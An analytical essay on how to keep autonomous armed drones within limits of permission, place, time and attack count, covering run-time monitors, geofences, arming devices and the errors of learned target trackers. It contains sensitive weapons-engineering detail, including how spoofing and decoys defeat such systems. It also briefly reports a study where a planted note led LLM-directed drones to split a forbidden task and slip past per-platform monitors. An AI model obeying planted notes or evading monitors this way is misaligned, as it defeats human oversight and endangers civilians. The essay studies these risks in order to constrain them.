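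The repaired drone can still attack a target its pilot has decided to leave alone. Suppose she marks a lorry, the link fails, smoke hides the lorry and the drone waits. When the link returns, she takes over, sees a child beside the lorry and flies off to look for another target. If the link fails again and the tracker picks up the lorry, the drone attacks it using the old mark. The rule permits this because she never cancelled the mark. The drone therefore passes verification, but validation fails because the rule doesn't reflect what the pilot wanted. The engineers can fix this by erasing the mark whenever the pilot takes over from Waiting, but the search won't flag the attack as a violation unless someone writes a stricter rule.

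Real link-loss logic has more states and timers. Adding a countdown from 60 to 0 would turn ten situations into at most 610, which a computer can search almost instantly. Position and speed are harder to check because they vary continuously. Engineers can reduce them to a few categories, such as inside or outside the permitted area, or derive a smaller model from the aircraft's motion, as *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) aims to do.

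Aviation researchers have already used model checking to test compliance with rules about permission. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes how Webster and colleagues checked a model of an unmanned aircraft's control system against the Rules of the Air. One rule forbids an aircraft to taxi without clearance from air traffic control, and it has the same logical form as a rule forbidding an attack without a mark.

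A successful search proves a property of the table, but the drone runs code that may implement the table incorrectly. The model also treats "tracker picks up an object" as a simple event, although on the real drone a program must identify that object as the marked lorry and can get it wrong. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a robot arm for catching space debris. Its developers wrote 20 requirements and checked them both by proof and with programs that monitored the arm as it ran. Some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation did not account for the limits of the physical hardware.

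Changing the table also invalidates the proof. The 2023 directive calls such a table a "state transition matrix" and says that changing it may require repeating operational testing of the whole weapon. Retesting seems justified even for small updates, since a single extra step caused the error above.

### How quickly the operator's judgement ages

The table includes the event "time runs out", and someone has to choose that time limit. A simple calculation shows how quickly the operator's last look at the target becomes less reliable as people move around.

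Suppose protected people, such as civilians or medics, enter the area at an average rate of $r$ per minute, and that this rate is constant. Divide a period of $t$ minutes into $n$ short slices. The chance that someone enters in any one slice is about $rt/n$, so the chance that nobody enters in any of them is $(1 - rt/n)^n$. As the slices get shorter, this approaches $e^{-rt}$. The chance that at least one person has entered is therefore

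$$P = 1 - e^{-rt}.$$

At an invented rate of 0.05 arrivals a minute, or one every 20 minutes on average, the chance of at least one arrival is about 0.8% after 10 seconds, 39% after 10 minutes and 99.8% after two hours. The 200-kilometre flight that worried UNN's expert would last two hours.

The same formula gives a time limit for the permission. If a commander will accept a probability $p$ that someone has entered since the last look, the permission should expire after $t = -\ln(1-p)/r$ minutes. At the same invented rate, a 1% limit gives 12 seconds and a 5% limit gives about one minute. On a road ten times as busy, these times would be a tenth as long. Such a limit barely affects most uses of target lock, but it rules out an hour-long search that relies on one look at a street.

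The rate at which people enter the area can change quickly, but the formula treats it as constant. A road can be empty at 14:55 and full of children at 15:00, when school ends. People also arrive in groups, so a single entry may be a bus with 40 passengers. Fighting can raise the rate, because medics and neighbours run towards an explosion. The formula is too pessimistic in some places because it counts people who enter and leave before impact. It also does not account for changes in people who were already there, such as soldiers who surrender.

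The operator also has to estimate $r$. Suppose she watches the road for ten minutes and sees no one. Even if the true rate were 0.3 a minute, six times the invented one, she would see an empty road about 5% of the time. At that rate, the chance that someone enters is nearly 5% within 10 seconds and 95% within ten minutes. Seeing no one for ten minutes can therefore justify a permission lasting seconds, but not one lasting another ten minutes.

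### Aborting or continuing

The military case for continuing is that anyone with a strong enough jammer can defeat a drone that aborts when it loses its link. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, goes further, arguing that autonomous aircraft are a sensible investment for wars between states only if they can find, prioritise and engage targets under preset rules without real-time human control. His paper is summarised in European Security & Defence's *Taking flight advances in airborne autonomy* (2021). Ukrainian units have a more immediate reason, which is that links can falter during a strike. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a strike about 20 kilometres away in which the drone kept its lock despite a patchy link, and other drones confirmed the hit. Pentagon policy allows for continuing, since the 2023 directive states that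 minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging targets.

The case for aborting is that an operator can't correct a mistake if the weapon continues without a link. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes January 2024 footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. If the drone had swerved into an ambulance, an operator with a working link might have been able to pull it away, though perhaps not in time.

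Makers of most loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking, advertise that an operator can authorise each strike and abort it over a two-way link. If that link fails, the operator can no longer abort the strike. The US guide recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software and suggests that it may need its own command channel, so that one fault doesn't disable both. A second channel helps less against a jammer that covers both frequencies than against a broken radio.

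Outsiders often have difficulty learning what a particular munition does after it loses its link. Watts and Bode, in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions*, warn that public information about these weapons' autonomous functions can be vague and contradictory. Manufacturers' assurances can also be ambiguous. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN that the company's system can recognise a target and make the final approach during a prolonged loss of communications, but that a human still has to be "in the loop". These claims are consistent only if the human's involvement comes before communications are lost.

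Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy could protect an area by jamming continuously. He replies that leaving a weapon with full authority on poor evidence doesn't defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would instead plan a reduced set of useful actions, and still allow attacks on some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree. This reply is persuasive for a weapon searching for its own target, but less so for a drone with a working lock 15 seconds from a tank, because turning away and continuing to observe would not stop the tank.

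How long the weapon flies alone therefore matters more than whether it continues. At an invented rate of 0.05 a minute, the chance that a protected person enters during the last 15 seconds is about 1.2%, and an operator with a link would notice only some of those people. Aborting every jammed attack would mean giving up many attacks to avoid a small risk, at least on a quiet road. After an hour alone, the chance is 95%, and the operator's last look is of very little use. A permission that expires a set time after that look would allow the 15-second flight and stop the hour-long one. Setting the time well would also require knowing how often operators with a working link call off an attack in its last seconds. The success rates quoted for Ukrainian drones don't show this, because they count only hits.

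## Enforcing limits on place, time and number of attacks

A permission to attack that expires after 15 seconds works only if something on the drone stops the attack when it expires. The program that steers the drone is poorly suited to this because it is large, its makers update it often, and it may include a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which draws on a research meeting in Shonan, states that complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is still not feasible. Engineers can instead leave the steering program unverified and add a run-time monitor, a small separate program that watches the flight and overrides the guidance when the drone is about to breach a limit. To enforce limits on place, time and number of attacks, the monitor needs little more than a position,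 a clock and a counter, so it can be small enough to verify.

### Simplex and the aviation standard

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. A complicated controller flies the aircraft, the monitor repeatedly checks each limit, and a simple backup takes over if the aircraft is about to break one. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace that architecture to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software safely and a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who described it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

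If the monitor leaves the complicated controller in charge only when the backup could take over at the next check and still keep the aircraft within its limits, the aircraft will stay within them however badly the controller behaves. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller works, so developers can replace the controller without redoing the proof, provided the new one can't fly the aircraft faster than the speed assumed in the proof.

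The standards body ASTM International wrote this idea into a civil aviation standard, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which makers show before flight that each component is good enough. It allows off-the-shelf functions not developed to aerospace standards.

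In return, the standard requires the monitor and backup to have the same level of assurance that the controller would otherwise have needed, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, who described the second edition while it was still a draft. In every condition in which the controller operates, some monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and some backup must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the makers must build it or forbid operation in that condition. This rule is hard to meet for a weapon, for example in the last seconds before impact.

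### What engineers have proved and flown

A geofence is a boundary that software prevents an aircraft from crossing. Many commercial drones have one, but it usually runs on the autopilot's own hardware and software, as Stevens and Atkins pointed out in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*. A fault that sends the drone off course can therefore also disable the geofence.

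NASA's Safeguard is a separate unit that avoids this problem. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes three nested boundaries. When the drone reaches the innermost, the unit warns the autopilot, which can turn the drone round. If the drone reaches the second, the unit triggers a separate mechanism that ends the flight, for instance by cutting power to the motors. The outermost is the limit the drone must never cross. The two inner boundaries move further inward as the drone flies faster, because a fast drone travels further after its motors stop.

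The NASA team used a proof tool to verify the algorithms that detect the boundaries, then flew Safeguard on several drones. In one series of flights, the drone repeatedly crossed a boundary while Safeguard only recorded what it would have done, and the team found no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, at 8 metres a second, the team made the autopilot ignore the warning, as a faulty one might. Safeguard then forced the drone to land before it entered the forbidden zone.

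Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, cut the power on two drones in 48 flights. The first cut came during an unplanned loss of control. When the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone surged upwards, began an emergency descent and drifted downwind towards the boundary. Safeguard cut the motors while a safety pilot was still trying to regain control, and the drone came down inside the limit.

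More recent work has tackled faster aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) proved that its controllers would keep a model aircraft inside a fence, but tested them only in simulation. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flights of a related method on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their software continuously predicts the path the jet would take if it began a level 180-degree turn at once. Let $h$ be the smallest clearance from any limit along that path. The software then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

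$$\text{command} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{pilot} + \lambda\times\text{turn}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply control shifts from the pilot to the turn. When the clearance is large, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally, but when the clearance reaches zero, $\lambda$ is 1 and the jet follows only the turn. The accompanying theorem shows that a modelled jet that starts within the safe region stays there, whatever the pilot does.

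The test pilot had instructions to break the limits, and in one test he tried repeatedly for ten minutes. The jet completed all 14 test points without crossing the fence. It did exceed its acceleration limits by fractions of a *g*, because its real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The theorem was correct, but it applies only to the model, which also treats the jet as a point and ignores wind.

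*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports that a language model commanded two small quadcopters inside a software geofence in August 2026. The drones flew no faster than 2 metres a second, inside a netted cage, with a human safety pilot holding a radio override. The geofence was part of the server that issued the commands, so it apparently would not restrict a drone the server could no longer reach.

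The architecture and the geometry should carry over to weapons quite well, but the outer layers of protection will not. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a further monitor on test aircraft such as the F-16, which hands control to a safety pilot when the software goes wrong. A weapon without a link has no pilot to take over. Enemies also have strong reasons to interfere with a weapon's navigation, whereas nobody was trying to interfere with that of NASA's drones.

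### How early the monitor must act

A monitor that waits until the drone reaches the boundary has waited too long, since the drone needs room to turn. Let $d$ be the estimated distance to the boundary, $v$ the speed, $t$ the reaction time, $s$ the turning distance and $e$ the largest possible position error. The monitor must act as soon as

$$d \le vt + s + e.$$

The reaction time runs from when the drone reaches the critical distance until it begins to turn, so it includes the wait for the monitor's next check. The turning distance is how much closer to the boundary the drone gets during the turn. If the drone is heading straight at the boundary and makes a level turn, this distance equals the turn's radius, $v^2/(g\tan\phi)$, where $v$ is the drone's speed, $\phi$ the bank angle and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the speed at the same bank angle therefore quadruples the turning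 distance.

Take an invented drone that flies at 30 metres a second, reacts in 0.5 seconds and turns within 60 metres, which requires a bank of about 57 degrees. With a perfect position estimate, it must start turning 75 metres from the boundary. Now suppose it loses satellite navigation and has to estimate its position from its own measured movements, with an error that grows by 2 metres every second. If the permitted region is a circle with a radius of 500 metres, the space in which the drone can fly shrinks quickly:

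| Time without satellite navigation | Position error | Margin | Radius left for flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 75 m | 425 m |
| 60 s | 120 m | 195 m | 305 m |
| 120 s | 240 m | 315 m | 185 m |
| 180 s | 360 m | 435 m | 65 m |
| 212 s | 424 m | 499 m | 1 m |

After about 212 seconds, nobody can prove that the drone is still inside the circle, even if it appears to be at the exact centre. It may well still be inside, but the monitor has to take its fallback action by then, however well everything else is working. Over a two-hour flight, the same drift would produce an error of more than 14 kilometres, so a long-range weapon needs some other way to correct its position, such as the image matching on Geran drones.

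The formula is also slightly too permissive. A quarter-turn at this speed takes about three seconds. During that time the position error keeps growing, and a wind of 10 metres a second towards the boundary would carry the drone at least another 30 metres. The drift of real motion sensors also usually grows faster than linearly with time. Engineers can add allowances for these effects, but each allowance shrinks the usable area, and in a small region the drone may turn back almost as soon as it arrives.

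NASA's Safeguard makes a similar calculation, with falling in place of turning. It adds together the distance the drone would travel forward as it fell without power, the navigation error and some buffers. The two drones that lost power travelled about 18 and 15 metres before landing, roughly 6 and 3 metres further than a simple calculation of a falling object predicts. Wind and lift from the slowing propellers probably explain much of the difference. For one setting, Geuther and colleagues had entered half the value needed to match the first fall and twice the value needed to match the second. Both drones stayed inside the boundary, but the errors went in opposite directions even though the flights were quite similar, both at about 5 metres a second.

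### When the position estimate is false

Jamming satellite navigation leaves the drone with no satellite position, which its software can detect. A false satellite signal is worse because it can give the drone a precise but wrong position, and the monitor would then apply a small margin around the wrong place. A geofence monitor in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) takes the receiver's reported GPS accuracy as an input, along with position and speed, but that figure is little help against false signals. It mainly reflects signal quality, so it can be excellent when a false signal is clear.

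The usual defence is to compare sensors that work in different ways. Suppose satellite navigation should be accurate to within 10 metres and the motion sensors to within 120. If both are within their bounds, their positions can't differ by more than 130 metres. A larger gap proves that at least one has failed, but a smaller gap doesn't prove that both are working, since a false position could still fall within the allowance. After a suspicious interruption, a cautious monitor therefore keeps using the larger error and doesn't cut its margin to 10 metres just because the satellite signal seems to have returned.

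When two sensors disagree, the monitor also cannot determine from them alone which one is wrong. It can enlarge its margin to cover both positions, consult a third sensor, or treat the position as unknown and take the fallback action. Safeguard, as Geuther and colleagues configured it, takes the strictest course and cuts power if either of its two GPS sources fails or if the two diverge too far. This protects better against a broken receiver than against a false signal that misleads both receivers in the same way, which is one reason to prefer sensors of different kinds. Young and colleagues paired GPS with a network of small ground transmitters, which is sensible on a NASA campus but would be difficult behind enemy lines.

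Mundane problems such as antenna placement can matter as much as hostile action. Geuther and colleagues moved the GPS antennas from a tray under the drone to its upper deck and reported that position error fell by "approximately 500%", presumably a factor of about five. In the margin formula, an improvement of that size could matter more than a much better controller.

Strict position checks have the same military disadvantage as aborting whenever the link fails, because an enemy can force drones to abandon an attack. But continuing without a trustworthy position, unlike continuing without a link, removes the limit on place, so the commander's judgement about who would be nearby no longer applies.

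### Where an armed drone goes when it stops attacking

When something goes wrong, a civil aircraft has fairly good options. It can land, climb to a safe height or fall into an empty field. An armed drone has no option as safe as these. If it turns away, it still carries explosives and must eventually come down somewhere. If it disarms and crashes, it leaves explosives on the ground where civilians may find them. If it destroys itself in the air, it avoids most of these dangers but scatters fragments over whatever is below.

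The margin also depends on the fallback. Suppose the invented drone is 100 metres up when its monitor cuts the motors. Ignoring air resistance, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and travels 135 metres forward, compared with 60 metres for the turn. Adding the reaction time, the monitor would have to cut power 150 metres from the boundary, but could start a turn as late as 75 metres from it. Cutting power is still more dependable, because it works even if the autopilot has failed completely.

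A designer might want the drone to turn first and cut power only if the turn fails. The drone would then have to start turning perhaps 225 metres from the boundary, before it reaches the line for cutting power. In a circle with a radius of 500 metres, that leaves a radius of 275 metres for flying, before any allowance for position error. A lower or slower drone would need less room.

Disarming can also fail because a wire breaks, a mechanism sticks, or the command never reaches the warhead. The fallback should therefore be tolerable even if the warhead stays live, which means the drone should turn away from people first and disarm on the way. Before launch, the operator can choose and load a place for failed drones to come down, such as an empty field inside the permitted region. The field may no longer be empty when a drone reaches it, just as the target area may have changed since the operator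 last saw it.

As the drone nears impact, the ways to prevent harm run out one by one. The hypothetical drone needs 75 metres to react and turn away from an object as wide as a building, so it can no longer avoid one in the last 2.5 seconds. If disarming takes half a second, it is no longer possible in the last 15 metres, and nothing else on board can change the outcome. Even if the drone disarms successfully at 20 metres, it still weighs several kilograms and is travelling at 108 kilometres an hour, which can easily kill someone.

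The coverage rule in the civil standard would forbid operation in those last seconds because no backup can keep anyone safe, so a weapon can't comply with it. The nearest equivalent is for the monitor to check every limit just before the last point at which the fallback still works, and to let the attack continue only if the predicted impact would also satisfy them. For the quarry, the predicted impact point must lie inside the region by more than the position error, and the predicted time of impact must be earlier than 14:00. This check can't account for a person who steps into view one second later. It also can't confirm that the object ahead is the right lorry, which requires a different kind of monitor for the image-recognition software.

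### Clocks, counters and arming devices

The same reasoning gives a margin for time. If the drone needs half a second to react and three seconds to pull away, and its clock may be one second wrong, the monitor has to intervene 4.5 seconds before the deadline. The drone should keep time independently, because many devices set their clocks from navigation satellites, and a false signal could then give the drone both the wrong place and the wrong time. A timer started at launch avoids this problem, though somebody still has to start it correctly.

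To enforce a limit on the number of attacks, the software can write the new count to permanent memory before the drone dives. A restart during the dive can then use up a permitted attack but can't allow an extra one. If the software counts the attack only after the dive, a restart partway through leaves that attack uncounted, and the drone may attack once too often.

A limit shared by several drones is harder to enforce. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulated four reconnaissance platforms directed by language models. A planted note led the models to split a forbidden task into four permitted parts. The monitor on each platform detected no violation, but a monitor that combined reports from all four did. When reports went missing, their system returned "unknown", whereas a simpler central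 monitor wrongly reported no violation. Drones that can't communicate have no combined monitor, so enforcing their shared limit depends on how the commander divided it among them before launch.

None of these checks helps if the guidance computer can override them. If one processor steers the drone, keeps the time, counts the attacks and sends the arming signal, a single software fault could freeze the clock, lose the count and arm the warhead at once. Designers can prevent this with a separate arming device, which keeps the warhead from exploding unless certain conditions hold. The device should have its own clock and counter, start in the safe state, and need a continuing signal from the monitor to stay armed, so that the warhead becomes safe if the monitor crashes. Some warheads cannot be disarmed once armed, and for those the device should delay arming as long as possible.

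The guidance computer and the arming device are much less likely to fail together if their failures are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each fails to stop a forbidden attack once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both devices fail together once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that one in ten of each device's failures has a shared cause that affects both, such as a common battery or the same faulty code. Joint failures then happen about once in 925 times, nearly 11 times as often.

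A second copy of the same program is therefore a weak safeguard. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites experience from nuclear plants, where software faults shared by identical copies are the main concern, so engineers use backups with different designs. Virginia Tech, a US university, argues for going further and building the override for drones in formally verified hardware, partly to protect against malware and rogue operators.

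Engineers can test such a device without destroying many drones. Geuther and colleagues built a simple box between Safeguard and an explosive wire cutter, with a switch that could send the firing current to a light instead of the cutter. In six flights, the light came on when the power would have been cut. In two more, the cutter severed a spare wire. They connected it to the motors only after these tests. Weapon makers could follow the same stages with an inert warhead, and would also need to record how often the device fails to return to its safe state.

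### What a proof of the monitor covers

The central calculation in a geofence is whether a point lies inside a polygon, which is harder to program correctly than it looks. Safeguard uses two methods. The first draws a line from the drone into the distance and counts the edges it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The second follows the boundary all the way round and checks whether it encircles the drone. Both can go wrong in unusual cases, such as a line that passes exactly through a corner. Young and colleagues say that formal proof helped them find problematic shapes of this kind, which a few dozen test flights would probably never have encountered.

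A proof like this covers every position and every allowed polygon, which flight tests cannot do. But it only covers the algorithm, and errors can still arise when the algorithm runs on an aircraft. The flight computer may round numbers that the proof treats as exact, the compiler may introduce an error, or the processor may be too busy to run the check on time. Engineers can extend the proof to some of these problems with considerable effort, or add margins and tests for them. The NASA team also developed the software to the agency's standard for mission-critical uncrewed spacecraft, which requires detailed documentation, risk assessment and extensive checking.

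The proof also assumes that the position error stays within its stated bound, that the drone turns as tightly as the model predicts and that the arming device works as commanded. In 2017, Young and colleagues listed vehicle dynamics and wind among the problems that still needed work, and the falls that Geuther and colleagues measured three years later suggest why. Flight tests can check these assumptions, but only for the aircraft, weather and interference tested.

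The monitor also depends on the boundary coordinates it is given. NASA applied aviation data standards to the coordinates it loaded so that it could detect any corruption between their source and the aircraft, such as a changed digit. These checks would not detect that an operator had drawn the region around the wrong quarry. The monitor would then work as proved and keep the drone inside the wrong region.

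## Errors in learned target recognition, and what can be detected in flight

A drone can stay within its limits on area, time and number of attacks and still hit the wrong lorry. Whether it does depends on two kinds of learned software. A recogniser labels the objects in a camera image, and a tracker follows one object from image to image. Onboard target selection needs a recogniser, but target lock can work with a tracker alone because the pilot has already chosen the target.

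### How recognisers and trackers work

Developers train a recogniser on images in which people have outlined and labelled the objects, adjusting it until its labels mostly match the human ones. In use, the recogniser draws a box around each region of a new image that resembles something in its training data, and gives the box a score for each class of object. The scores for one box add up to 1, as probabilities would, but they only compare the classes the recogniser was trained on. A recogniser trained on horses, cows and cars has no class for a giraffe. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a giraffe that a standard recogniser labelled a horse with a score of 0.96.

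A tracker starts from a single example, the object the pilot marked. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) describes a leading model, SAM2, which keeps the first image and the six most recent ones in memory and searches each new image for the region that best matches them. The recent images let the tracker keep up as the lorry's appearance changes, but they also make mistakes persist. If the tracker switches to a neighbouring lorry, the recent images in its memory soon all show that lorry, stored as the target.

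### How the attack ends up on the wrong object

The simplest error is a wrong label, such as "tank" for a tractor towing a long pipe. With onboard target selection, a wrong label can be enough to start an attack. A tracker can also start on the right object and then switch to a similar one.

Videnović and colleagues ran 11 trackers on 180 everyday videos in which at least a third of the frames contained something similar to the target. The share of frames in which the tracker was on the target ranged from 67.8%, for a tracker from 2021, to 94.4%, for their own. These shares don't show how often a weapon would hit the wrong target, because it hits whatever the tracker is following at the end. A tracker that followed the right lorry for 14 seconds and switched to another object in the fifteenth and final second would score 93%, but the weapon would hit the wrong object.

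In *SOI is the Root of All Evil*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much look-alikes harm tracking, an effect they call similar object interference (SOI). Whenever one of four leading trackers drifted off its target, they greyed out the look-alikes. The trackers' scores, which had been between 70 and 75 out of 100, rose by 2.3 to 4.4 points, and the trackers quickly drifted again once the masking stopped. The title somewhat overstates the result, since the best tracker scored only 78 even with the look-alikes masked.

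Smoke or a bridge can hide the target completely, leaving the tracker with nothing correct to match. *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (2026) shows a tracker switching to a wrong target while the right one was hidden, and says the tracker may recover afterwards. Look-alikes make recovery harder. In a very small test reported in *EdgeDAM* (2026), a tracker with a large memory recovered from all three interruptions when the scene contained one or two horses, but from only two of three when it contained three horses. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026) warns that look-alikes sometimes lead to "incorrect but visually plausible localization". Such errors are especially hard to detect because the tracker's output looks normal.

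Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use, makes all these errors more likely. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how developers commonly split one collection of images at random into a training part and a test part. Both parts then contain the same places, seasons and cameras, so a good test score is weak evidence of how the model will perform in conditions missing from the collection, such as snow.

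Tracking scores vary widely with the kind of video. *How Far are Modern Trackers from UAV-Anti-UAV?* (2025) tested 50 trackers on video of drones filmed from other drones, and they averaged about 30 out of 100. Even top trackers scored below 15 when the target was fully hidden or the light changed. These scores don't carry over to ground targets, because a tiny drone is harder to follow than a lorry. But a buyer who had seen only the scores of 70 to 75 on ordinary video would have greatly overestimated how well trackers can follow drones.

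An enemy can also create a shift on purpose. An inflatable tank may fit the stored description of a tank, while camouflage may stop a real tank from fitting it. The decoy is probably more dangerous to people nearby, because it attracts attacks to wherever it stands, whereas a drone that fails to recognise a camouflaged tank will often do nothing. However, if an army disguises its vehicles as civilian ones, its opponent may loosen the stored description until real civilian vehicles fit it too. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026) investigates whether a subtler method, making small deliberate changes to images, can exploit look-alikes to confuse a tracker.

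### Why the drone can't confirm that it has the right object

A drone can check its position against a second instrument, but it has no such check on which lorry it is following. Wang and colleagues could mask the look-alikes only because people had already labelled the target's true position in every image, so they call their method impractical for deployment. Researchers can also calculate a tracker's error rate by comparing its output with such labels. A drone in flight has no labels, and after communications loss no pilot sees the image to supply them.

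A high confidence score can't replace the pilot, because the same program produces both the score and the label. Whatever makes the program mistake a tractor for a tank also raises its score for "tank". When Wang and colleagues sorted their trackers' results, they needed a "failed but confident" category.

The tracker's rejected candidates can sometimes give warning of an error. SAM2 produces three possible outlines of the target and uses the one it scores highest. Videnović and colleagues found that, shortly before a failure, one of the rejected outlines often already contained the look-alike. A monitor could treat that disagreement as a reason to abort, but it could not tell which outline was right, and it would miss the error if all three outlines agreed on the wrong lorry.

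Engineers would also have to remeasure the value of such a warning after every update. Videnović and colleagues used it to improve SAM2's memory, with clear gains on their videos, but *SAM3RL* (2026) reports that most of that gain disappears on the newer SAM 3.

### Two targets among 200 civilian vehicles

Even a very accurate recogniser can be wrong in about half of its target reports. Suppose an area contains 2 targets and 200 civilian vehicles, and the recogniser finds 95% of targets and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for targets. On average, it classifies about 99% of the vehicles correctly but gives 1.9 correct alarms and 2.0 false ones, so 51% of its alarms are false.

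In general, let $t$ be the number of targets, $c$ the number of civilian vehicles, $h$ the share of targets found and $f$ the share of civilian vehicles misread. The share of alarms that are wrong is then about

$$\frac{fc}{ht+fc}.$$

A drone that examined the vehicles in random order and attacked at the first alarm would hit a civilian vehicle about 45% of the time. This is slightly below 51% because an area with six wrong alarms raises the average number of wrong alarms a lot but still leads to only one strike.

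The 1% also has to cover the drone's whole encounter with a vehicle. If it applied to each image and the errors were independent, ten images of the same car would give a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure would be lower because much the same error usually recurs in successive images, but a manufacturer that quotes "1%" should say whether the rate is per image or per encounter.

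A smaller search area can help a great deal, depending on why the operator chose it:

| Search area | Targets | Civilian vehicles | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area | 2 | 200 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 51% |
| A tenth of it, chosen at random | 0.2 on average | 20 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 51% |
| A small area around a reported target | 1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 10% |
| The same small area after the target has left | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 100% |

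Searching a smaller area makes each alarm more likely to be correct only if the operator knows something about where the targets are. Searching a random tenth of the area gives a tenth as many false alarms, but each alarm is no more likely to be correct. The operator's knowledge goes out of date, and once the target has driven away, every remaining alarm is false. A short time limit therefore also makes alarms more reliable, although it does not change the recogniser.

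With target lock, the 200 vehicles in the district hardly affect the error rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the pilot marks a genuine target 98% of the time and the tracker slips to another vehicle in 3% of attacks. About 5% of attacks then go wrong. More vehicles elsewhere in the district would not change that, but a crowded road would raise the 3%. The advantage lasts only as long as the lock does. If the drone loses the lorry it was tracking behind smoke and searches for anything that fits the description of a lorry, it is again selecting a target onboard from all the vehicles in view.

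### Calibration and unfamiliar objects

Engineers can calibrate a recogniser by adjusting its scores so that, for example, about 90% of the objects that score 0.9 really are targets. The calibration holds on average for objects like those used to make it. A change in the mix of vehicles is enough to make it inaccurate, even if every vehicle looks exactly as it did in the test, and the mix keeps changing in war as vehicles flee, hide or burn. In a test with 100 targets and 100 civilian vehicles, the recogniser above would give 95 correct alarms and 1 false one, so engineers could fairly report that 99% of its alarms are correct. Among 2 targets and 200 civilian vehicles, 49% of its alarms would be correct.

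Scores are also a poor way to detect objects outside the training classes. Lee and colleagues took recognisers trained on everyday objects or road scenes and tested them on photographs of other things. With the cut-off score set to keep 95% of the known objects, between 72% and 81% of the unknown ones also passed.

A more direct test for unfamiliar objects compares a network's internal description of an object with stored descriptions of known objects of similar size, and flags the object if it fits worse than 95% of them. With this threshold, which accepts 95% of known objects, 14% to 44% of unknown ones also passed, depending on the photographs. This is a big improvement, although the test still accepted a zebra as a horse.

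The test is mathematically guaranteed to refuse at most 5% of known objects, provided that they come from the same mix as the stored ones. It has no such limit on how many unknown objects it accepts. For a weapon, this second error matters more, because a drone might wrongly attack the unknown objects that the test accepts.

*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses a second, large model to check each of the first model's labels. When the method rejected 5% of known objects, it accepted 6.56% of unknown ones, compared with 44% for the test by Lee and colleagues on a comparable pair of photograph collections. A large model needs more computing power, which a cheap drone may not have.

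If these checks worked as well as they did on photographs, they would reduce the share of alarms that are wrong in the area with 200 civilian vehicles. Keeping 95% of the right alarms would leave 1.8 right alarms. The test by Lee and colleagues would leave 0.28 to 0.88 wrong alarms, so the share that are wrong would fall from 51% to between 13% and 33%. The second model would reduce it to about 7%.

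These calculations are probably optimistic, because the unknown objects in the experiments included many animals and food items, whereas a civilian lorry can look very like a military one. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) sorted unknown objects by their similarity to the known classes and found that recognisers mistook the most similar ones for known objects most often. If the training data contained many civilian lorries, a misread lorry may not be unfamiliar, so this kind of test may miss it.

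Montoya and colleagues also counted the unknown objects that the software missed entirely, which the usual scores leave out. The methods they tested correctly identified only about 14% of the unknown objects closest to the known classes, and 3% to 9% of the most distant ones. They drew no box around most of the others. A drone won't attack an object its recogniser misses, but it won't turn away to protect it either. If the operator has set "abort if a person is near the target", missing a person in an unfamiliar posture could be as deadly as mislabelling one.

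### Agreement between sensors

Designers can require two different sensors to agree before an attack. If each has the error rates above and their errors are independent, both will find a target about 90% of the time and both will misread a civilian vehicle once in 10,000 times. The area then produces 1.8 correct alarms and 0.02 false ones, so about 1% of alarms are false.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the sensors' errors are independent. If one in ten of each sensor's errors has a shared cause, as in the earlier example of the arming device, both misread a vehicle about once in 925 times, and the share of wrong alarms rises to 11%. For example, a wall can block the view of two sensors looking from the same direction, or an enemy can build a decoy that resembles a tank in more than one way.

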